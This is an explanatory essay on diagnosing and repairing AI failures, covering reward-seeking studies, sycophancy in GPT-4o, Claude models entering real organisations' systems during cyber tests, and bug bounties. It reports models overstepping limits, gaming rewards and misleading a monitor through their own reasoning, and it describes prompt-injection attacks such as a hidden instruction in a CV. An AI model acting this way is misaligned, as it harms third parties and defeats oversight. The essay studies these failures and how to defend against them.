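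Højmark and colleagues considered a more general habit that training might favour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on information about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developers' intentions.

To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents containing opposite information. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of one reinforcement-learning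 run, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The gap between the copies is therefore a better measure than either copy's rate alone.

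Fourteen coding tests support the finding, using documents about harmless matters of style, such as whether the grader likes double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during the run, though how strongly varied by test. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

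The researchers also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that other people had trained to hack their rewards. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the reward-hacking versions.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The attempt was a course project on one model family, so it doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

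Training on more varied tasks may favor reward-seeking. Suppose a developer spreads a fixed amount of training evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for earning a high score. Training reinforces each trick on only 1 percent of the tasks, but a habit of working out what the grader checks can raise the score on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. This is still a hypothesis about real models, and the Olmo result doesn't test it directly.

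Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that may help to settle such questions by measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has checked the framework on real reinforcement-learning runs. They want to help developers address the "root cause" of misaligned traits, by which they mean a pressure in training rather than a defective component.

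Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to train away. When a network relies on the wrong cue, engineers usually add examples in which that cue fails, as Pomerleau did by altering the grass. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on the new examples too, so training doesn't penalise it. Correcting the reward doesn't solve this, because even a perfectly accurate grader would give the same score to a reward-seeking model and to one that does what the developers intended.

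## How engineers and companies respond when a deployed model misbehaves

Users notice a misbehaving model long before anyone knows whether a line of code or the training objective is responsible. Its engineers have to restore acceptable service first, so they rely on practices that work without a diagnosis. They investigate the cause later, and the company may change its explanation more than once.

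### Eighteen engineers and their bugs

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers, each responsible for a machine-learning model in use at a company. Some worked at firms with fewer than 100 employees and others at firms with more than 1,000, on products such as self-driving vehicles, banking services, advertising and chatbots. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) has the same number of engineers and many of the same quotations. It appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two papers count as one study. The researchers recruited the engineers through professional networks and open calls in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and only a few described work on language models.

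Most of the bugs in the interviews had happened to only one person, but four engineers had accidentally reversed the labels in a classifier's data, and three had forgotten to set random seeds. One engineer forgot to strip apostrophes from the text for a language model, another found a corrupted default value for missing data, and a third found a data field in which half the entries had been empty for a "long time".

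The symptoms varied much less than the causes. Often a model that had scored well in tests did far worse as soon as it went live, and the engineer couldn't tell why from the drop alone. Several engineers had no systematic way to find the cause, and one "just sort of poked around" until the answer turned up. These are still ordinary bugs in that each fault has a location, although the long tail of rare causes makes a fault hard to recognise from its symptoms.

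Locate-and-delete debugging worked well in one case. An engineering manager who had worked on self-driving vehicles recalled a large code change that added new ways of varying the training data. The change also reversed the correct answers or, in the 2024 version of the story, swapped two variables. A colleague noticed the mistake while reading the code before release. The manager couldn't think of another way anyone would have found it, because it would have lowered accuracy only slightly. Such a small drop is plausible if the mistake affected a small part of the data. When one training example in twenty has the wrong label, the other nineteen still push the weights in the right direction.

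Another engineer in the same industry doubted that "debugging" was the right word for much of the job. When a model did badly on some group of cases, this engineer looked for more examples of that group, which felt closer to "sampling the world for more data". The engineer said that perhaps there was no bug and the model had just not seen enough such cases. If so, engineers fix the model by adding training data rather than deleting anything.

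Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem. To sort bugs into useful categories, a team needs to know exactly when its model is underperforming, but to know that, it needs to know which bugs are present and how much each one matters.

### Restoring service without a diagnosis

Many of the interviewees' companies borrowed their routines from reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. One engineer is on call for a week or two, records each incident in a shared queue and writes a report at the end of the shift. The team often can't keep up with the queue, so many bugs wait. Meanwhile, it can limit the damage in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

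A service-level objective is a minimum standard that a team commits to meeting, such as 95 percent accuracy for an image classifier. If accuracy falls below it, the system is broken by definition, whatever the cause. Engineers then don't have to treat every wrong answer as a bug, but the approach works only if they can measure accuracy soon enough to act. An engineer in finance said that the correct answers needed for this arrived at least two weeks late, and sometimes never. With a two-week delay, a classifier that labels 10,000 film reviews a day would label 140,000 before anyone could see that its accuracy had fallen below the target.

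Teams that can't get answers quickly monitor the data instead, with an alarm on each input and output. If 100 alarms each have an independent 1 percent chance of going off needlessly on a given day, at least one will do so on 63 percent of days. One interviewee estimated that 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action. Engineers who get used to ignoring alarms may also ignore a real one.

Slicing means dividing a model's results by customer, region or some other property and comparing the groups. In the earlier example, a film-review classifier gets 500 of 10,000 reviews wrong. If 150 of the errors fall on the 300 reviews that came from a phone app, the classifier is wrong on half of the app's reviews and on 3.6 percent of the others. The engineer now knows where to look, but not why the errors occur. The app may be cutting off the ends of long reviews, which is a bug, or its users may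 write in slang that the training data lacked. Slicing helps only if the failures cluster in a group that somebody has recorded, because if they are spread evenly, every group has about the same error rate.

In a rollback, engineers replace the misbehaving version with an earlier one. Some teams also keep a fallback model, often simpler and less accurate, which takes over when the main one fails. Engineers who use either method assume that the trouble came with the new version. If the program that loads the data has started to deliver blank reviews, the old model will fail on them too. The old version must also still suit its users, and going back to it brings back the errors that the update fixed.

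Other teams replace the model with a newer one. One interviewee's company retrained its model every day to keep it from going out of date. Nobody in the study had a scientific method for choosing how often to retrain. Frequent retraining protects a model against gradual changes in the world, but a corrupted data feed will corrupt the next model too.

In a staged release, engineers send a growing share of traffic to a new version, starting with perhaps 1 percent of users, and stop if something goes wrong. Before that, some teams run the new model in "shadow mode", where it processes live requests but users don't see its answers. Shadow mode can't show how people will react to those answers, which matters for a product such as a recommendation system. Early stages can also miss rare failures. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and fails badly in one of every 100,000, a release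 to 1 percent of conversations will produce one such failure every ten days on average. A staged release works only if the failure occurs at an early stage, somebody recognises it and the team has time to wait. One interviewee said that trying out a single new feature took more than three months.

Engineers also put hand-written rules around a model. Shankar and colleagues describe a customer-support chatbot that sometimes made up opening hours in its suggested replies. The team added a filter that blocked any reply containing a time. Another team's model kept failing to identify the president of Egypt, whose name has many English spellings, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Fixing the model would have required relabelling all the training data. Such rules work only if the failure involves something a simple program can detect, such as a time of day.

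The rules also tend to stay in place. One engineer explained that removing a filter was too risky even after the model improved, because other parts of the system might have come to depend on it. The shop's programmer could replace a temporary workaround with a corrected comparison and check the result, but these teams end up maintaining both the model and a growing list of exceptions.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

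On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

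The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests of knowledge, skill and behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them formally reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but their pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. The company weighed the good measurements against the testers' unease and decided to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

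The A/B test was a staged release, and it failed because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also added a reward signal based on those ratings. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on the ratings makes the model more flattering, and the change will look like an improvement in a test based partly on the same ratings. Including more users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem.

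OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, intended to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, if two changes each gave 20 percent of the total reward to a signal that favours agreeable answers, the main signal would supply only the remaining 60 percent.

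| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from either new signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total reward with one change | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total reward with both changes | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When either change is made alone, honest answers still get more reward than flattering ones, so each change passes its own test, but the two changes together make flattery more rewarding. Removing either change would prevent the failure, and neither is more the root cause than the other. Cook described the same pattern in accidents.

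OpenAI gave little evidence for its explanation. It wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without one of them, so by Zeller's standard the explanation remains a hypothesis. The company's first statement had said only that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found that statement "relatively thin". He preferred the later, longer explanation, which he compared to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

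OpenAI could act without knowing the cause. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback removed all of the update's changes, wanted and unwanted. This helps when several changes interact, because engineers don't have to work out which of them caused the problem.

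OpenAI's lasting changes were to its procedures. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates. Like the shop's regression test, a sycophancy test guards against a failure somebody has already seen. Seven months later, users began to notice OpenAI's models mentioning goblins, a habit nobody had a test for. Taking testers' unease seriously is more likely to catch an unfamiliar habit, but only if someone notices it and managers listen.

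### Models that entered real systems during tests

Anthropic faced a more serious failure in the summer of 2026. Developers test how well a model can attack computers by giving it an invented target and a hidden piece of information to find. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A fourth incident became known in August. All four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner.

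The open connection was an ordinary fault. The environment was clearly supposed to be sealed, but it was misconfigured. An engineer could close the connection and verify that it stayed closed. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment.

The models' use of the connection is harder to classify, and Anthropic's view changed over six weeks. The middle entry below comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

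| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment |
| August 31 | An operational failure, along with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task |
| September 9 | A configuration error that exposed a second failure, misaligned behaviour, with no single root cause in training |

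In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had made an honest and arguably reasonable mistake, because they often described the real internet as a simulation in what they wrote while working. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

The investigators had meanwhile run experiments in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of an incident, changed the evidence it was given and observed what it did next. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The investigators added different pieces of evidence and measured how often the model continued to interact with the real system.

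| Evidence added to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the target was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, but evidence that the model lacked permission changed it a lot. These paired runs, of the kind Zeller recommends, identify a condition that controls the behaviour. But that condition is in the model's input, and the experiment doesn't identify a defective part of the network.

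Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, responded differently. When the investigators made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but it tended to explain it away during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term "recklessness" for the tendency to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm.

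A third model had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this because the model was the most recent of the three. When investigators later restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the original run was weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

### The search for a cause in training

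Anthropic then looked for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", which are tasks with a setting for the model to act in and a rule for scoring the result. A flawed environment can reward cheating or set a task that nobody can complete honestly. The share of training episodes with mild forms of the biased reasoning fell from 3.4 percent early in training to 2.0 percent late in training. If flawed environments had taught the model to reason this way, the share should have risen.

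The investigators found a closer match in a small group of computer-use tasks, where Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the website or application was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 percent of all its training episodes. Some of the tasks were broken and could not be solved as intended. The model was right that the setting was simulated, as it usually is in training. Anthropic suggests that this may have inclined its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the habit came from training conditions that no engineer would call a mistake, since developers have good reasons not to train a model on other people's live systems. But the habit became rarer during Mythos 5's training, so this explanation is also incomplete.

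The best lead was Anthropic's decision to leave out a few training environments that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Like OpenAI a year earlier, the company had weighed a weak sign of a problem against evidence that people preferred the product.

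It now considers the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from the midpoint with a wider set of these environments. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the new training and 4.1 in the released model. This is good evidence that such training reduces the behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the behaviour came from.

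Another experiment supports the suspicion about flawed environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, the model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. Training in flawed environments can therefore produce this kind of misconduct, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5.

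### What each remedy could reach

The companies' explanations differ in how specific they are, and so do their repairs.

| Failure | Cause the company named | Main remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's poor answers in 2025 | Three separate infrastructure faults | Correct each fault | New faults of the same kind |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Several training changes in combination | Restore the earlier model | Any flattery in the earlier model |
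| Claude's access to the internet during tests | A configuration error | Seal the environment and verify it | Work that requires internet access |
| Claude's disregard of evidence | No single root cause | Repair environments and add alignment training | A lower rate of the same behaviour |

The last two entries describe the same incidents but need separate remedies, as another case shows. In July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access when the model took unauthorised actions against people unconnected to the test. AISI had allowed the access deliberately, so the incident couldn't be blamed on a connection left open by mistake. AISI (2026) responded with better isolation and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and investigated the model's alignment separately. Anthropic likewise concedes that containment and monitoring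 don't address why a model acted as it did.

Containment is still the more dependable of the two because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Anthropic now has a program that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. The company also asks its partners to give models limits as explicit instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that access is impossible. The experiment on Opus 4.7 supports this, since a clear prohibition stopped that model completely.

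A safeguard is weaker if it relies on a model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors other models by reading records of their work afterwards. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50 percent when researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the record. The reasoning that accompanied the misconduct had also led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. Reliability engineers count on separate layers of defence to fail independently, but here one cause defeated two of them.

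Changes in training can reduce the misbehaviour itself, but only partly. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Much of that improvement reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was, since the rate for the older Opus 4.6 was 21 percent. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake. An engineer can close an incident ticket after fixing an open connection, but could not close one based on these figures.

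Companies have begun to adapt their reporting to such cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unwanted model behaviour. OpenAI published six reports with it.

Rollback can also accomplish more when engineers use it before a model is finished. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from weights saved before the habit appeared. This removed the behaviour without anyone having to find it in the network. Anthropic also changed the training environments before resuming, because the old ones would probably have taught the model the habit again.

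## Bug bounties and security guidance for AI models

Companies also learn about failures from outsiders, and many pay for the information. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who privately report security flaws in a company's products. Bounties are part of a system that security teams developed for handling flaws in ordinary software, and AI companies have adopted parts of it.

### From report to patch

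A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody break a security policy, such as a rule that customers may see only their own orders. Suppose a researcher finds such a flaw in the program that runs the shop's website. The usual handling has five steps:

1. Report: she privately tells the program's supplier how to reproduce the problem.
2. Identifier: the supplier or another authorised body gives the flaw a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw is under discussion.
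3. Severity score: an analyst rates the flaw from 0 to 10 by answering set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account.
4. Patch: the supplier removes the faulty code. Until then it may offer a mitigation, which reduces the danger but leaves the code in place.
5. Disclosure: after an agreed period of secrecy, the supplier and the researcher publish the details, and customers install the patch.

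The CVE Program's method of counting vulnerabilities reflects locate-and-delete debugging, because a flaw counts as separate partly on the basis that it has its own fix. Under the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation deciding whether a report contains one vulnerability or several should consider whether the flaws are "Independently Fixable". An older version of the rules, *CVE Counting Rules*, explains the test as whether a programmer could write a code fix for one bug alone.

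### A learned flaw in the same system

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. In a thought experiment from the center, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if a learned flaw, the weakness of classifiers trained by gradient descent to adversarial examples, received a CVE number.

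It is hard to know who should receive a report of a flaw in gradient descent, because gradient descent has no supplier and companies rarely reveal which algorithms their products use. The rules at the time allowed the flaw to have an identifier, but nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so a single identifier would have had to cover every product that used it. Several people at the center thought the flaw belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses instead.

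The severity score was 10.0, the maximum. Analysts score the reasonable worst case, which includes a car crash for an algorithm that might run anywhere. The same score would apply to a photo album that mislabelled a dog. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring method was unsuitable for such flaws.

Patching was the hardest step because no general fix existed. Even finding the affected systems would have been difficult, because security scanners typically identify a product's version and look up its known flaws, and the version seldom shows how a supplier trained the product's model.

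Disclosing a vulnerability is still useful for informing users when no patch is coming. There is less reason to keep it secret first, because the secrecy is meant to give the supplier time to write a patch. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that disclosures about machine learning should do more to inform users. It adds that defenders may have to attack their own system to find out whether it is vulnerable, which is less often necessary with ordinary software.

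### OpenAI's bounty rules

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). The programme excluded most problems with its models' output. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechTarget). Because these issues often needed substantial research, OpenAI asked people to report them separately. The exclusion made sense for a programme that pays per bug, because if a thousand prompts bring out the same tendency, it isn't obvious whether the company owes one reward or a thousand.

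In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for some harms that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. One category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a user's AI agent do something harmful or leak the user's information. To qualify, the behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

With this rule, OpenAI acknowledges that the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next, so a single demonstration proves little. It also accepts that an attack can be worth paying for if it works often enough. The threshold helps staff discard flukes, but it doesn't separate dangerous attacks from harmless ones. An attack that works 30 percent of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 300 of the first 1,000 agents that encountered it.

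A threshold also makes reports harder to check. Suppose a reviewer runs each attack ten times and accepts the report if the attack works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40 percent would pass 37 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 60 percent would fail 17 percent of the time. Repairs are hard to judge by a threshold too. If further training cut an attack's success rate from 60 to 40 percent, the attack would no longer qualify for a reward, but it would still work in two out of five runs.

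The 2026 rules still favour discrete bugs. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems that come with clear recommendations. An outsider can recommend removing an agent's permission to send email but can rarely say how to change the training objective, so the rules favour failures that engineers can repair in the software around the model.

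OpenAI's public bug bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, which get past safety training. The company occasionally runs private bounties for certain kinds of jailbreak, such as those that could help someone cause biological harm.

### What other companies accept

OpenAI's distinctions are common in the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies. It found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 percent mentioned AI-specific flaws. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of these flaws.

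| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Bug bounty programs accepted reports most consistently when the flaw broke a familiar security rule, such as who may read a file. Some security specialists argue that this is the right test. They consider a command that leaks private data a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

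The most common reason companies gave for excluding a flaw was a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight cited. Seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and only two said they couldn't patch the flaw. A company can therefore reject a report about a learned tendency without saying whether the tendency is a bug.

### Paying for a pattern of failure

A bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 tried to reward evidence of a model's tendencies. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports on the language model OLMo and earned $7,400. The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so they had to write down what OLMo was for before anyone could show that it had failed.

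Many participants submitted one prompt that produced one harmful answer, as they might for an ordinary vulnerability. The judges usually sent these reports back, because one bad answer from a model that sometimes fails does not establish a systematic problem. On the first day, the judges introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a demonstrated pattern. By that evening they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to demonstrate patterns and eventually earned $2,350.

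Some repairs changed only the documentation. When a participant showed OLMo giving legal advice, some of it invented, the organisers amended the model's description to exclude legal advice. This warned users who read the description, but the model would still answer legal questions.

The event also uncovered a more ordinary problem in how the organisers had connected WildGuard, a second model meant to screen harmful requests. WildGuard prompted OLMo to refuse these requests, when it could have triggered a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and an engineer could fix it in the code that joined the two models.

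### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Programs give commands to databases in languages such as SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a customer typed into a form. If that text contains a command, the database might carry it out. Exploiting this flaw is called SQL injection.

The standard fix is a parameterised query, which gives the database the command and the customer's text separately. The database parses the command first and treats the text only as data. Locate-and-delete debugging works very well here because a programmer can find the unsafe query, rewrite it and know that the fix holds for every input, including untested ones.

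In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C writes that security professionals often assume prompt injection is the same kind of problem as SQL injection. He calls the comparison dangerous. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the sentence as an instruction.

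The recruiter's instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data, but the marks are part of the same sequence, and how reliably they work depends on the model's training. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

He therefore advises developers to limit the damage. A model that reads text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger, so an assistant that processes outside email should not have access to sensitive tools. Ordinary code should restrict the system's actions, because an attacker can't override it with persuasive text. Developers should also log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an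 attacker can always reword the instruction. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

David C also notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults. He fears a similar wave if companies add language models to most of their products before they plan for prompt injection.

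### Whether training or design can solve it

Some researchers train models to put the developer's instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C's point about tokens shows that nobody built a boundary between instructions and data into the model, but this training could still work. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built in, such as the one between clear and ambiguous requests.

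A learned boundary is itself a tendency. Suppose training cuts an attack's success rate from 20 percent to 1 percent. An attacker whose text reaches 10,000 agents would still hijack about 100 of them, and none if the boundary were as strict as a parameterised query. The attacker can also search for the wording that works best, so a success rate measured on known attacks may be too low.

Other researchers accept that the model can be confused and use ordinary code outside it to limit what it can do. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. For example, the code could let an assistant read the day's email and write a summary but block it from sending anything. That restriction would hold whatever the emails contained, so this approach comes closest to the guarantee of a parameterised query.

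The restriction also makes the assistant less useful, since it couldn't reply to a customer who wanted to arrange a meeting. It wouldn't protect the recruiter either, because the candidate's hidden sentence is meant to raise a score that the recruiter wants the model to produce.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that products in use still lack a complete defence against prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. It reports that Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems for clients, found working agents that would reveal their tools and demonstrate them after a single prompt. OpenAI offered to pay for prompt injections that work at least half the time, which implies that it expected people to find some. These examples don't settle whether better training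 or design could succeed, because a product may not use the best defence available.

### Reporting flaws in models

Jailbreaks and similar flaws can affect several companies' models at once, but someone who finds one may have to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and most asked for the model's name but not how the user had accessed it. Developers need that detail because the same model may run in several products with different settings.

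Longpre and colleagues developed a system for reporting AI flaws that builds on their 2025 proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The system accepts any flaw, including those that involve no attacker or have not yet caused harm. The person reporting first answers whether harm has occurred, whether somebody could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are required. The system then produces a standard report that the person can download or send to several developers and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while developing the system, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

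Other proposals also focus on getting information to the right people. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, set out the framework that the DEF CON event tested. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres where a developer could subscribe to every report tagged with its model's name, and legal protection for people who test models in good faith. These measures can work without a patch, because a warning is useful even if nobody can remove the flaw.

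Vulnerability databases still deal mainly with the software around a model. A memory error in a machine-learning library gets a CVE number like any other bug. Flaws in applications built on models can get one too. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists CVE-2025-32711, a flaw that could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A CVE working group has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should receive numbers, and minutes of the CVE Board record its view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

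Flaws in a model's learned behaviour fit less easily into lists of software vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's 2026 rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it seems to exclude many jailbreaks, since safety training is an imperfect defence. The separate AI Vulnerability Database gives its own numbers to flaws in AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries there, all from 2022 and 2023. The CVE list already had about 140,000 entries in August 2020.

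## Recalls, corrective action and liability

Public authorities must also respond when a product that relies on a neural network malfunctions, often under laws written for physical goods. Under the US Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and remedy it free of charge. If a batch of brake hoses cracks, the manufacturer identifies the faulty hoses, lists the cars that have them and replaces them with better ones.

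The standard recall form suits that kind of failure. It has fields for the component's part number, the share of vehicles with the defect, the cause, and how the "remedy component" differs from the recalled one. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filled in the form because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the component is the driving software that Waymo released between August 20 and November 5, and the part number is "N/A". All 3,067 vehicles have the defect. The field for the cause is blank, though Waymo gives an explanation in the defect description.

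### How the cars came to pass school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17 based on a single media report, but its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

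Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events that month. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. By this account, the old feature and the new prediction method together caused the failure. OpenAI similarly suspected that several changes had combined to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

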